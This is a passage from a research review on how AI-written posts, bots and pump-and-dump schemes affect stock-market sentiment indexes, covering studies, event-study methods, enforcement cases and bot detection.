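The ban provides less evidence about the quality of the articles. Bradshaw and colleagues compared trading in the ten minutes before and after each article appeared, a window short enough to exclude most other news. Trading volume rose by 15.6% after human-written articles and by 8.0% after AI-assisted ones. AI-assisted articles also moved prices less, drew fewer comments, and were less likely to become Editor's Picks. But authors chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference could come from the kind of company or author.

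Market reactions appear to depend partly on the author's experience. AI-assisted articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the site drew significantly stronger reactions than those by people who joined in the months just after ChatGPT's release. Experienced authors may give the chatbot better material or catch more of its mistakes, and they may also have more followers.

A weak first reaction is consistent with the return results. If investors trade little on machine-written articles, any information in them enters the price slowly, and their tone can predict the next week's return. Hirshleifer and colleagues explain their result similarly. The other possibility is chance, since an estimate 2.1 standard errors from zero is not especially rare in a study that tests many relationships.

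AI also made articles easier to write, so more companies were covered. At the peak of AI use, the share of firms with coverage on Seeking Alpha rose from roughly 40% to 47%, mostly because authors began covering small companies they had ignored. Liquidity, or how easily investors can trade without moving the price, improved by 5% to 6%, and prices reflected news faster. The added coverage also helps a sentiment index, because a company without articles has no sentiment to measure. But much else changed in markets during 2023, so a rise in coverage during the AI boom is weaker evidence of AI's effect than a fall after the ban would be.

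The ban also did not remove all AI writing. Hirshleifer and colleagues' detector still flagged about 3% of articles. Some of their writers may have ignored the rule, but the detector may also have flagged articles written entirely by people. It would miss AI text that writers had learned to disguise.

Hirshleifer and colleagues also split their data at the ban. Before it, an author's AI probability was 4.2 points higher for an unfamiliar company. Afterwards the difference was 0.45 points, indistinguishable from zero. They applied this split to the reasons for using AI and to readers' comments, but not to returns, retail trading or price gaps. There were so few machine-written articles after the ban that those estimates would have been very imprecise.

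### How a chatbot answers an investment thesis

Much of the text on a forum consists of replies, which chatbots can also write. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, tested how the tone of WallStreetBets would change if a chatbot wrote the replies. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small conversational language model, answer 28,922 posts labelled "Due Diligence" from 2013 to 2022. For 15,206 of these posts, they could compare its answers with people's direct replies. Nearly all of the human replies predate ChatGPT, so they show what people write without its help.

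To measure tone, they gave a language model the post, with or without a reply, and asked whether the stock was more likely to go up or down in the short run. They then read off how strongly the model favoured each answer:

p(up) = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

A and B are the model's scores for "up" and "down". If A is higher than B by 2, p(up) is 0.88. The effect of a reply is p(up) for the post and reply together minus p(up) for the post alone.

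The average post scored 0.63 for bullishness. Adding a human reply lowered the score by 0.23 on average, to 0.40, since people on WallStreetBets often reply with doubt or mockery. Adding the chatbot's reply instead raised it by 0.03, so the same post scored 0.26 higher with a chatbot reply than with a human one. Telling the chatbot to act as a professional investor removed only about 14% of that gap.

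The chatbot's replies were more bullish than human replies under both bullish and bearish posts, and the gap under bearish posts was 85% to 90% as large as under bullish posts. So the chatbot wasn't only agreeing with whoever it answered, since that would have made its replies to bearish posts more bearish than human ones.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues suspected that the optimism came from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text-continuing program into an assistant that answers requests. To check, they generated replies with the version of Mistral without this training. When they also used this untuned version to score the replies, its own were 0.02 more bullish than human ones, while the chatbot's were 0.11 more bullish.

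The drop from 0.26 to 0.11 also shows how much the gap depends on the measuring tool. In the main test the same model wrote and scored the replies, and it may have favored its own style. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because the gap remained positive in all 16 subgroups, whichever model did the scoring. One small model from 2023 may not be a good guide to current assistants, which were trained differently. Nobody posted these replies, so the test also leaves out the choices a person makes in writing the prompt and deciding which answer to post.

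Real posts show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that machine-written text was more positive than human text on both Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets. The gap shrank to about a quarter of its size when they compared texts by the same person, so most of it reflects differences between people who use AI and those who don't.

If the machine share of a forum's replies went from 10% to 40%, an index of their average score would rise by roughly 0.08 with the 0.26 gap, or 0.03 with the 0.11 gap, even if no one changed their mind. As in the mixing model, a steady shift like this does little harm to a forecast, but a machine share that varies sharply from day to day would harm it.

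The loss of dissent may matter more. Under a rule that required both scoring models to agree, 25.2% of human replies made the conversation more bearish, compared with 7.6% of the chatbot's. An index of disagreement, which helped forecast trading volume, would fall as chatbots replaced human repliers.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues also found that scores that include the chatbot's reply are still associated with later returns. The association was strongest over one to five days and faded by ten days. It was weaker before 2020, for small companies, and for posts matched to the next day's return or a later one. The researchers describe it as an association, not a trading strategy.

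The score covers the post and the reply together, and the chatbot changed it by only 0.03 on average, so most of the information probably came from the person who wrote the post. The chatbot is also newer than the posts, so its training text may have included what later happened to some of the stocks. That would make its replies look better informed than those of a chatbot replying when the posts were written.

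### Aggregate indexes before and after 2022

These studies examine individual posts, or stocks on the days when machine-written posts appeared. By contrast, the sentiment index a trader buys combines all posts into one number. Testing whether that index still works would mean comparing its forecasts before and after language models became common. Most of the evidence comes from sample periods that end too early for this comparison.

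| Study | Text | Sample period | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookson and colleagues, *The Social Signal* | StockTwits, Twitter, Seeking Alpha | 2012–2021 | 0 |
| Kilian and Kleffmann | WallStreetBets, three stocks | November 2020–May 2022 | 0 |
| Chen, Peng and Zhou | StockTwits | January 2010–June 2023 | 7 |
| Hirshleifer and colleagues | Seeking Alpha, WallStreetBets | December 2022–December 2024 | 25 |
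| Wagner and Metzler | 14 Reddit forums | January 2016–April 2026 | 41 |

The table's WallStreetBets test from the meme-stock period comes from Kilian and Kleffmann (2026), *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*. They scored 623,360 posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia with a word list and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rated bullishness and sarcasm separately. The language model gave a richer description of the posts, but its relationship with returns differed from stock to stock and did not provide a stable forecast. The data end six months before ChatGPT's release, so machine-written posts can't have caused the instability.

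The longest record is a European Central Bank index that Wagner and Metzler, in *When the crowd speaks*, built from 8.49 million Reddit posts. They had GPT-5.1 label each post as positive, negative or neutral, then dropped off-topic posts and those with uncertain labels. These filters do not remove machine-written posts. Posts with more votes and comments count for more. Each day, the index compares the weighted number of positive posts with its average over the past year, does the same for negative posts, and subtracts one result from the other. This removes slow drift in tone, including any that machine-written posts might cause, but not the effect of a sudden surge in such posts.

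In their main test, Wagner and Metzler used WallStreetBets posts to predict the level of the S&P 500, which they also measured relative to its past year. They controlled for the previous five days of the S&P 500 and of the VIX, a measure of expected volatility. Higher sentiment preceded a higher S&P 500 the next day, and this result is unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficients for the previous five days of sentiment add up to about half the coefficient for the most recent day, so some of the effect disappears within a week. The effect was 3.4 times as large when the market was falling as at other times.

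Two of their tests measure only how well the index did after 2022. An index of posts about 41 companies connected with AI, from January 2023 to April 2026, had a smaller next-day coefficient that was not statistically reliable. That sample has a third as many days and covers different stocks, so the smaller coefficient isn't evidence of a decline. The other test used data from before 2024 to predict a weekly survey of American individual investors in 2024 and 2025. Adding the Reddit index reduced the typical forecast error by about 1%. After three years of chatbots, the index still contained a little information about what other investors would say, though that is much easier to predict than prices.

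Wagner and Metzler also tested whether their main relationship was stable, using a Chow test, which checks whether the same equation fits the data before and after a given date. It found breaks at the GameStop peak in January 2021 and at June 2021. Because the test covers all 20 coefficients together, the breaks may reflect changes in the role of past prices or volatility rather than sentiment. Wagner and Metzler then estimated the equation separately for 2016–2020, 2021–2022 and 2023–2026.

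That split is the closest any study in the table comes to a before-and-after comparison of an aggregate index, but it can't isolate the effect of machine-written text. Retail investors' share of American stock trading fell from nearly 25% during the pandemic to 17% in early 2026, which would weaken the link between their mood and prices even if people had written every post. The effect is also larger in falling markets, so the index would look weaker in a period with fewer declines. GPT-5.1 may also have learned from its training text how events in the older posts turned out, which could make its labels for those years look too good. None of the studies in the table measures how an index's predictive content changes with its machine share.

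### A test that would measure the damage

A better test would use many stocks, because the share of machine-written posts, φ, differs across stocks on the same day. A researcher would estimate φ for each stock on each day, correct it for detector errors, and group the stock-days by φ. They would then forecast returns in every group with the same equation, estimated on posts from before November 2022. If machine-written posts destroy information, the forecasts should get worse relative to a simple historical average as φ rises.

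The comparison should use forecast errors as well as the slope of the line. If 30% of the posts are machine-written and equally cheerful every day, re-estimating the line makes it about 1.4 times as steep (1/0.7), but the forecasts are only as accurate as before. A researcher who looked only at the slope could wrongly conclude that AI had improved the index.

The machine share also isn't random, since WallStreetBets users turned to AI after heavy retail buying. The Seeking Alpha ban helps with this. One could track the site's index for the same stocks before and after the ban and subtract the change in a StockTwits index, which would remove anything that affected all online sentiment at that time. But the ban cut the machine share by only about ten percentage points. In the simple mixing model, a machine share of 10% barely reduces an index's predictive content unless the tone of the machine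 posts varies a lot, so the ban, though a clean event, is probably too small to measure the effect of flooding.

ChatGPT outages are another possibility, and Hirshleifer and colleagues cite research that uses them. Outages are unrelated to news about any particular stock, but the research found that informed trading fell during them, presumably because investors also use ChatGPT to analyse companies. An outage therefore changes both the posts and the trading, and either could cause a worse forecast that day.

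Sample size is the hardest problem. Cookson and colleagues' estimate for StockTwits, based on 819,000 firm-days, was about five standard errors from zero. If machine-written posts had halved the coefficient midway through such a sample, the difference between the two halves would be only about 1.25 standard errors, too small to tell from chance. Detecting it with a t-ratio of 2 would take more than two million firm-days, even if the machine share were known exactly. A single index for the whole market gives about 250 observations a year, so a study using one would take far longer.

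Studies should also test outcomes other than returns, because readers' buying can move prices but can't change profits already earned. If an index with a high machine share still predicted earnings surprises, its text would contain information about companies.

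## Bots and pump-and-dump schemes: event studies and enforcement cases

No one has collected enough data to compare whole sentiment indexes before and after ChatGPT. It is easier to study single episodes, in which a large number of posts about one company suddenly appear, and check what its share price did next. In three such studies, the price tended to fall back slightly in the days after bots or coordinated accounts were active. Nearly all of that evidence predates ChatGPT. Regulators have since punished at least one trader for false stories written by an AI tool, but proven cases are still few. Many recent pump-and-dump victims got their tips in private chat groups, which no sentiment index covers.

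### How an event study works

An event study measures how a price moved around one kind of event, after removing the movement that the whole market explains. The researcher first fits a line linking the stock's return to the market's return over a stretch of earlier days. Fan, Talavera and Tran (2019), in *Social media bots and stock markets*, used 100 trading days that ended about two weeks before each event, so that the event itself could not distort their estimate of normal behaviour. The rest is subtraction:

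abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

If a is 0 and b is 1.2, the stock usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 1% and the stock rises 4%, the abnormal return is 2.8%. The researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns over several days, then averages the totals over many events. Any one company may have other news on the same day, but the good and bad news should roughly cancel over many events.

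An event study can detect smaller effects when it covers more events. For large British companies, abnormal returns over five days typically have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, so a single event is too little to detect an effect of half a point. With 328 events, the standard error of the average is 3.4/√328, or 0.19 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of that size.

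### Spikes in tweets about tiny companies

Thomas Renault applied the method in 2017 to very small companies whose shares trade through dealers and not on an exchange. American enforcement records from 1996 to 2015 show that pump-and-dump schemes mainly target such companies. According to LeCompte, in *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter*, Renault collected tweets about these companies from October 2014 to September 2015. He counted a day as an event if the number of tweets about a stock was more than two standard deviations above its average for the previous week and at least 20 different users had posted. His main test left out stocks below ten cents and companies worth less than $1 million.

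On the day of a spike, the average stock gained 6.5% more than an index of very small companies. It had gained 3.1% the day before. Over the next five days, it lost 2.5%.

Heavy discussion of these stocks on Twitter was a warning that their prices might fall. The mixing model allowed for this case, in which a sentiment index still predicts returns, but in the opposite direction from what its users expect. Traders would have found it difficult to profit from the fall, because they can seldom borrow such companies' shares to sell short.

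The fall undid only about a quarter of the two-day gain, which is less than a pure pump and dump should produce, so some of the spikes probably followed real news. If schemes and real news raised prices equally, and the gains from schemes disappeared completely within five days while the gains from news lasted, then about a quarter of the spikes were schemes. The share would be higher if the gains from schemes take longer to disappear, and the abnormal returns Renault measured did stay mostly negative for the rest of the ten days tracked.

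User interactions, like the price pattern, suggest manipulation. Renault found five groups of users who interacted constantly with each other but rarely with anyone else. They appear to have driven the spikes by tweeting and retweeting from fake accounts. Still, the sample covers less than a year, and nobody has matched those accounts to the people who sold the shares.

### Bot tweets about large British companies

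Fan and colleagues studied much bigger companies. They collected 69.76 million tweets from August 2015 to July 2018 that contained the name of a company in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and kept the 55 companies with at least 100 tweets a day. They identified bots by posting habits, such as tweeting at night or repeating the same message. The average company drew 1,852 tweets a day, about 97 (5%) of them from bots.

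Most of these bots were probably not promoting shares. When bot tweets about manufacturers surged, the most common words included "bag", "handbag" and "leather", which suggests advertising. Words such as "buy", "target" and "loss" were common only in tweets about financial companies. A tweet also needed only to contain a company's name to be counted, and one of the 55 companies is the cruise operator Carnival, so some of the tweets were probably about carnivals rather than the company.

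When bot tweets about a company were one standard deviation more positive, the company's return that day was about 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points higher, depending on how one reads the units. The link was slightly stronger for human tweets. Neither kind of tweet helps much with forecasting, because the tone of one day's tweets had no reliable relationship with the next day's return.

The results on returns also changed between versions. The first draft, Fan, Talavera and Tran (2018), used two years of tweets and reported no significant link between bot tweets and daily returns, but a negative intraday effect on prices that disappeared within 30 minutes. The 2019 version, which preceded a 2020 journal article, used three years of tweets and reported a significant daily link. It also reported a significant intraday link, but in its tables no estimate linking bot tweets to five-minute returns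 is more than about one standard error from zero. The evidence that bots moved returns is therefore weak.

In both versions, more bot tweets went with higher volatility and trading volume. Fan and colleagues suggest that a few hundred tweets at the right moment could raise trading volume by several percent. But company news can prompt bots and people to tweet and traders to trade at the same time. The only control for such news is the number of *Financial Times* articles, which averaged one per company every 16 days, so most news went unmeasured.

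Their event study covers days when the number of bot tweets about a company more than doubled and rose by more than 100, with the increase among the largest 5% of that company's daily changes. The 328 surges in positive bot tweets came with no reliable price change on the day, but the stock lost 0.40% over the next five trading days, or 0.48% after adjusting for the market. After the 181 surges in negative bot tweets, the price fell 0.24% and then more than recovered, though neither move is clearly distinguishable from chance.

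A pump and dump should raise the price before the price falls, but here it didn't rise. The bots may have praised companies whose shares had already peaked, or the fall may have been due to chance. The same results include 18 estimates for returns, and about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Surges also clustered in time. On the busiest day, in January 2017, there were 29 surges in all kinds of tweets, which looks more like a market-wide event or a quirk in the data than 29 separate campaigns. Surges on the same day are exposed to the same news, so the 328 surges provide less evidence than 328 independent ones would.

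One of their examples shows how large a flood of bot tweets could be even before language models. On March 29, 2017, the number of bot tweets containing "Barclays" rose from 5 to 14,668, all of them negative. If a company had that many bot tweets and 1,755 human tweets, the average in the sample, bots would account for 89% of the total. Barclays shares fell 0.35% that day and more than 5% over the following week, without rebounding. The British government also gave formal notice that day that it was leaving the European Union, so there were other reasons for a bank's shares to move.

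### Bots that repeat a company's good news

Bots can also distort a price without writing anything. In *Machine Tweeting*, a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, Chen (2026) studied 8,779 tweets in which 982 American companies announced their quarterly results between 2008 and 2022. Bots had replied to, quoted or reposted 12.6% of them. Chen measured the bots' potential reach for each tweet as the logarithm of the number of accounts that followed them plus the number they followed.

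When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the company's stock gained 0.26 percentage points more than the stocks of similar-sized companies in the three days around the tweet. It then lost about 0.10 points over the next four trading days. The effect appeared only when the company's profits had disappointed analysts and the tweet was much more cheerful than the results justified.

Chen calls such tweets sugarcoated, and measures how sugarcoated each one is by comparing two rankings. The first sorts tweets into tenths by tone, and the second sorts companies into tenths by how far profits beat or missed the forecasts. If a tweet is in the top tenth for tone and the company's results are in the bottom tenth, the tweet scores 10 − 1, or 9.

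Retail investors seem to have done the buying. They bought more than they sold for a week after tweets that bots had spread widely, and the link with bots was strongest on the first day. Human attention was also linked to larger gains, but these did not reverse. People were more likely than bots to post a reply that corrected the company's tone.

Bots may post more about stocks that already excite investors. To address this, Chen used Twitter's removal of large numbers of automated accounts in early 2019, which affected companies with many bots more than companies with few. The difference between the two groups' price reversals shrank afterwards, as one would expect if bots had caused some of them. The test measures reversal as the return over days 0 to 2 minus the return over days 0 to 6. This equals the return over days 3 to 6 with its sign reversed, so it captures the later fall but not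 the initial rise. The years after 2019 also include the pandemic and the GameStop squeeze, which may have changed trading in popular stocks more than in obscure ones.

Chen's sample also omits companies that had collapsed or left the exchange by the end of 2022, because Chen started from companies whose shares cost more than $5 at that time and then looked back to 2008. Manipulators would be most likely to choose the omitted companies.

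Chen also cites research by Hanousek and colleagues that avoids some of these difficulties. They relied on changes in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and in the technology for solving them. These changes are unrelated to any particular company's profits. More bot activity was associated with more disagreement among investors.

The people in Chen's study may not have intended to manipulate anything. The company wrote a flattering but accurate tweet, and software repeated it. An AI detector would not help filter out such reposts, because a person probably wrote the original.

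### What a reversal can and cannot prove

The sizes in this table are not directly comparable, because Chen's figures are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the bots' reach and the other two studies' figures are averages for a whole surge.

| Study | What increased | Price at the time | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault | Tweets about tiny American companies | +6.5% on the day | −2.5% over five days |
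| Fan and colleagues | Positive bot tweets about large British companies | No reliable change | −0.40% over five days |
| Chen | Reach of bots repeating earnings tweets | +0.26 points over three days | −0.10 points over four days |

A price fall after a surge fits manipulation, because the manipulator's selling and the disappointment of later buyers both push the price down. Sincere buying pressure can produce the same pattern, as can people overreacting to real news and tweeting about it. The stocks in Renault's study had risen the day before the spike in tweets, so some users were probably tweeting because the price had already moved.

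For very cheap shares, the way prices are recorded can create a reversal. Suppose dealers will buy a share at 10 cents and sell it at 11. On a day when everybody is buying, the last trade is at 11 cents. On an ordinary day it is equally likely to be at 10 or 11, which averages 10.5. The recorded price therefore falls by 4.5% on average, although no one has changed their mind about the company. Renault's pattern was stronger for lower-priced and smaller stocks. That could reflect manipulation, since manipulators would choose such stocks, but these stocks also have the widest gap between buying and selling prices.

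The lack of a reversal doesn't rule out manipulation either, because a promoter who sells slowly over several years causes no spike or sudden fall for an event study to detect. To prove manipulation, an investigator has to show that the promoters said something false or hid something important, and that they were trading at the time. Researchers rarely have the trading records, but regulators can demand them.

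### Who buys, and what they lose

Investors' account records can show who bought into pump-and-dump schemes. Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?*, matched 470 schemes with the trades of more than 110,000 customers of a German bank. According to Dolan (2026), in *Who really buys into pump-and-dump stock scams?*, the schemes ran from 2002 to early 2015. Most of the list came from the German financial regulator, and the rest came from consumer protection sites, financial forums and complaint boards.

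The researchers counted a customer as a participant if the customer bought the promoted stock within 60 days of the start of the promotion. Some of these people would have bought it anyway, so they ran two checks. Purchases jumped just as the promotion began, but the price had not jumped just before. The promoted stocks also attracted far more buyers than other stocks with similar recent price movements.

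About 7.6% of the customers bought into at least one scheme. The average participant invested €6,449, or 11% of their portfolio, and lost 28% of that investment, which is roughly €1,800 or 3% of the portfolio. Leuz and colleagues estimated that the average scheme cost German online investors at least €1.45 million in total, which is what about 800 buyers would lose at €1,800 each.

A pump-and-dump scheme can succeed with few buyers, so it may leave little trace in the public posts that sentiment indexes measure. A promoter who can reach 800 willing people by email or in chat groups doesn't need to change the average tone of a forum with millions of users.

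About 15% of the participants bought into four or more schemes, and they lost 24% on average. Some were day traders who may have known what they were buying and hoped to sell before everyone else. Investors' portfolios and past trading predicted participation better than age, income and similar characteristics did. The journal version, *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (2026), gives these findings as reasons to doubt that standard warnings would deter every kind of buyer.

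The figures describe one bank's customers in one country, before language models. Automated writing may let promoters reach more people, but a substantial group of investors was already willing to buy when promoters had to write everything themselves.

### Seventeen articles about soda ash

The clearest case of machine-written market rumours comes from China. On August 3, 2026, the Sichuan securities regulator announced that it had fined a private investor, born in 1997, who had used an AI tool to write false stories about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used in making glass. The investor was trading soda ash futures, contracts whose value depends on the chemical's price, at the same time. The finance site 金融界 reported the penalty in *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026).

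On November 28, 2023, the investor's account on Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu, posted four similar articles claiming that a boiler had failed at the company's plant in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later it posted 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the plant. The AI tool had worked from rumours about the company that were already online.

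| Date | Articles | Total views by the next day | Views of the most-read article |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | 4 | 2,061 | 1,749 |
| November 30, 2023 | 13 | 6,733 | 2,219 |
| Total | 17 | 8,794 | |

In the first batch, one of the four articles got 85% of the views, so the other three added little. In the second batch, the most-viewed article got only a third of the views, so posting 13 versions of the same false story roughly tripled the audience. A person would have found it tedious to write that many versions.

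The stories had a small audience, but some investors asked the company about them on the Shenzhen stock exchange's question-and-answer site, and others complained to the regulator's hotline. The company had its lawyers pursue the author. The regulator confiscated the 85,000 yuan the investor had made after fees and also fined the investor 400,000 yuan.

The investor argued that the offence was trivial, that the articles had not affected the market, and that the trading profit did not come from them. The regulator rejected these arguments. Its standard method counts any profit from futures trading during the period of the false stories as illegal gains, so it did not need to show that the articles had moved the price. The penalty is therefore proof that the investor published false stories and made money, but not that the stories caused the profit.

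The case also shows why the tone of a text can mislead an index. A broken boiler is bad news for the company that owns it, but a stopped plant supplies less soda ash, which is good news for anyone who has bet on a higher soda ash price. A sentiment index for the company's shares would have become more negative, while traders in the soda ash market, where the investor was trading, had a reason to bid prices up.

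The effect 17 articles could have on an index depends on where they appear. They would make up 11% of one day's posts about the average stock in Cookson and colleagues' StockTwits sample, but 43% of a month's messages on the Yahoo board of a typical company around 2000.

金融界 also describes a second case, which the Beijing securities regulator decided in May 2026. In August 2025, one person published an article on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with public channels, that falsely claimed a listed company had large new chip orders. Another person rewrote the article and exaggerated the claims further. The second person asked for leniency, arguing in part that AI had generated the text. The regulator refused and fined the two 200,000 and 250,000 yuan, although they had made only 120 and 174 yuan. The evidence that AI wrote the text is the defendant's own excuse, which is weaker than the finding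 in the Sichuan case.

A lawyer told 金融界 that anyone who publishes false information is responsible for it, whatever tool produced it, so the excuse that AI wrote the text will rarely work.

### A promotion in ordinary posts

American regulators are still bringing cases with no sign of AI in them. In January 2026, the market regulator, the SEC (2026), charged the firm RB Capital Partners and its two owners over the shares of Solar Integrated Roofing, a small, struggling company. According to its complaint, from January 2021 to June 2024 the firm and one of the owners told the public on social media that the stock was an attractive long-term investment, while secretly selling large amounts of their own shares at a profit. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges. These are allegations, and the SEC's summary mentions neither bots nor AI.

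In February 2023 the roofing company announced that a large national bank had given it a $10 million line of credit, which the SEC says was false. The next day the share price rose by 40%, and trading volume was roughly 500% higher than the day before. The price rise was far larger than the one that followed the average spike in tweets in Renault's study. The announcement seemed to be news about the company's finances, which gave investors more reason to act than strangers' enthusiasm did.

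The methods in the first half of this section would also have little chance of detecting a promotion that lasted three and a half years. Such a promotion has no sharp starting date, and a researcher would treat posts that stay equally positive for years as part of the normal tone of a stock's discussion.

### Public posts or private chats

Many recent schemes never appear on a public board. In September 2026 the Singapore police warned of a resurgence in pump-and-dump scams, with 21 cases reported since July (Chen, 2026, *21 cases of ‘pump-and-dump’ stock market manipulation scams recorded in two months*, *Straits Times*). The scammers mostly approached people through social media or messaging services such as WhatsApp, then added them to chat groups and posed as experienced investors.

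The early tips sometimes made money, which built trust. Victims then received an urgent recommendation for a company listed in Hong Kong or the United States. Accomplices in the group posed as administrators, wrote to victims privately and asked for screenshots of their purchases. The police believe the accomplices used the screenshots to claim a reward for each victim who invested. In one case, five people bought 1,037,000 shares in a Hong Kong company. The price fell by almost 75% within a week, and together they lost more than HK$4.6 million, or about S$744,000.

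Two American reports from the same autumn describe similar groups that promoted fake trading platforms. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, covers an SEC suit against two shell companies that allegedly impersonated advisers from well-known financial firms and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people through WhatsApp groups and a fake AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports losses of more than $15 million from fake AI trading schemes. The two totals may overlap. These schemes were not pump and dumps, since a platform that does no real trading has no price to inflate. They attracted investors with the promise of AI trading, but neither report establishes that AI wrote the messages.

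These cases show that private chats are now a common route, but not that most schemes use them. Police mainly hear from victims, and people who lost their savings after weeks of personal messages have a clear reason to report it. Someone who bought a stock after reading a stranger's post may never realise there was a scheme. The two Chinese cases and the RB Capital case all involved public posts.

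If organisers moved to private groups, their posts would no longer distort the average tone of a public sentiment index. But the index would also give no warning, because the price could double and collapse while the company's public board stayed quiet. Some excitement would probably still reach the index, since people post about stocks that have just risen. It would appear only after the price had moved, just as message boards tended to follow prices in 2000.

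### How many cases involve machine-written text

The table lists the cases by where the promotion took place and what the record says about AI.

| Case | Where the promotion ran | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soda ash, Sichuan | Public articles | The regulator found that an AI tool wrote them |
| Chip orders, Beijing | Online articles, the first of them on WeChat | One defendant said AI wrote the text |
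| RB Capital, United States | Public social media posts | The SEC's summary does not mention it |
| Share scams, Singapore | Mostly social media contacts and chat groups | The police warning does not mention it |
| Fake trading platforms, United States | WhatsApp groups | It was the product on offer |

Only the Sichuan case includes an official finding that a language tool wrote the false text, but 金融界 reports that several regional Chinese regulators have acted against AI-written rumours in 2026. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* presents Yang and Menczer's study of a network of malicious accounts, run on AI, that appears to have promoted cryptocurrency scams. Researchers can describe what such accounts posted, but unlike regulators, they can't force the owners to hand over trading records.

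The small number of proven cases is poor evidence that machine-written posts are rare. A regulator has to show that a statement was false or misleading and that the person responsible knew it or should have known. The offence doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the statement, so investigators have little reason to find out and even less to mention it. The charges against the RB Capital promoters would be the same even if a chatbot wrote every post from 2023 onward.

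Language models may be most useful to scammers in the schemes that leave the least public evidence. In the Singapore scams, people had to befriend each victim, answer questions and keep up the pressure for weeks, and the organisers apparently paid them per victim. A chatbot could do much of that work at almost no cost. No case described here establishes that one did, and the messages are in private groups, where researchers cannot read them or run AI detectors on them.

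### What a record of caught schemes leaves out

Enforcement cases come months or years after the conduct. The Sichuan penalty came 32 months after the articles, and the Beijing penalties about nine months after theirs. The SEC charged RB Capital 19 months after the alleged scheme ended and five years after it began. If charges took as long as they did for RB Capital, a promoter who started using ChatGPT on its release in November 2022 would not be charged until late 2027. Most schemes that use the better models of 2025 and 2026 can't have led to enforcement cases yet.

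Enforcement records also leave out the schemes that regulators missed, so a rise in AI cases might mean more manipulation or only more attention to AI. Chinese regulators seem to have used harsh penalties to deter such rumours in 2026, with fines of 200,000 yuan and more for profits of under 200 yuan. The American record may contain fewer AI cases simply because the SEC describes its cases differently.

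Schemes that get caught probably also differ from those that escape. The Sichuan investor posted 17 similar articles from a single account within three days. A more careful person could use 17 accounts, each with its own style, and wait longer between posts. Suppose there are 100 careless schemes and 100 careful ones, and investigators catch one in ten of the careless schemes and one in a hundred of the careful ones. The record will then contain about ten careless schemes and one careful one, and anyone relying on it alone would wrongly conclude that machine-written manipulation is nearly always clumsy.

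## Detecting bot accounts and coordinated campaigns

Enforcement records mostly contain schemes whose organisers were careless, and detectors of machine-written text can't classify most short posts. Investigators therefore also examine individual accounts and how groups of accounts behave together. This approach has exposed large bot networks, including one that promoted the stocks of tiny companies. But it works best on crude automation, and a filter that deletes suspicious accounts can harm a sentiment index more than the bots did.

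### Clues beyond the wording

The account behind a post has a creation date, a profile, followers and a posting history. An investigator can check whether it posts at all hours or was created within seconds of hundreds of similar accounts.

Some accounts look normal one at a time and suspicious only as a group, because they post the same wording or links, or post at nearly the same moment. A common method counts the matching posts for each pair of accounts and adjusts for how much the two accounts post. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, use

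w = c / √(n₁n₂)

where c is the number of matches and n₁ and n₂ are the two accounts' numbers of posts. If two accounts post 20 times each and 12 posts match, w is 0.6. If two news accounts post 1,000 times each and 100 posts match, w is only 0.1. Without the adjustment, the news accounts would look more suspicious, although they match only because they cover the same events.

Varied machine-written text mainly stops detectors from using shared wording as a clue. It also makes profiles and conversations less useful, because a language model can write a plausible biography and reply sensibly to strangers. It does not change when an account opened, when it posts or whom it follows. A campaign also has to keep mentioning the stock it promotes, but honest posters on that stock's board mention it too, so a shared target is weak evidence of coordination there.

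### Tiny stocks beside famous ones

The largest study of bots in stock discussions, *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018), predates ChatGPT. It covers about 9 million tweets from May to September 2017, each containing the dollar-sign ticker of at least one of 6,689 stocks. The researchers found 1,926 spikes, which they defined as hours when the number of tweets about a stock was more than ten standard deviations above that stock's average.

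About 60% of the tweets in these spikes were retweets, compared with 23% in the whole collection. Many listed a few famous companies next to a string of tiny ones, whose shares mostly trade through dealers and not on an exchange. The companies in a tweet usually had no industry in common, and their sizes differed more than those of companies picked at random. Among the dealer-traded stocks, smaller companies tended to appear in the spikes more often than larger ones.

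Cresci and colleagues then examined the 25,957 users behind the 100 largest spikes. Their program turned each user's actions into a string of letters, with one letter for each kind of action, and looked for users whose strings were suspiciously alike. It classed 18,509 of them (71%) as bots. Over the following months, Twitter suspended 9,490 of the 25,957 users (37%), including 48% of those classed as bots and 8% of the rest.

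The 71% figure covers accounts behind the most extreme bursts of retweeting, so it is far too high as an estimate for stock discussion in general. The program also flags accounts that behave alike, which can include people who mostly retweet. Cresci and colleagues did not test whether the tweets moved any prices.

Using only posts that mention exactly one company, as Cookson and colleagues did with StockTwits, would have kept most of this spam out of a sentiment index without identifying bots. The rule excludes any post that mentions a tiny stock alongside a famous one. An index that credits a tweet to every company it names would have counted each retweet once for every tiny stock it named.

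### A network that posted its own refusals

In 2023, Yang and Menczer found a network of accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. They searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers.

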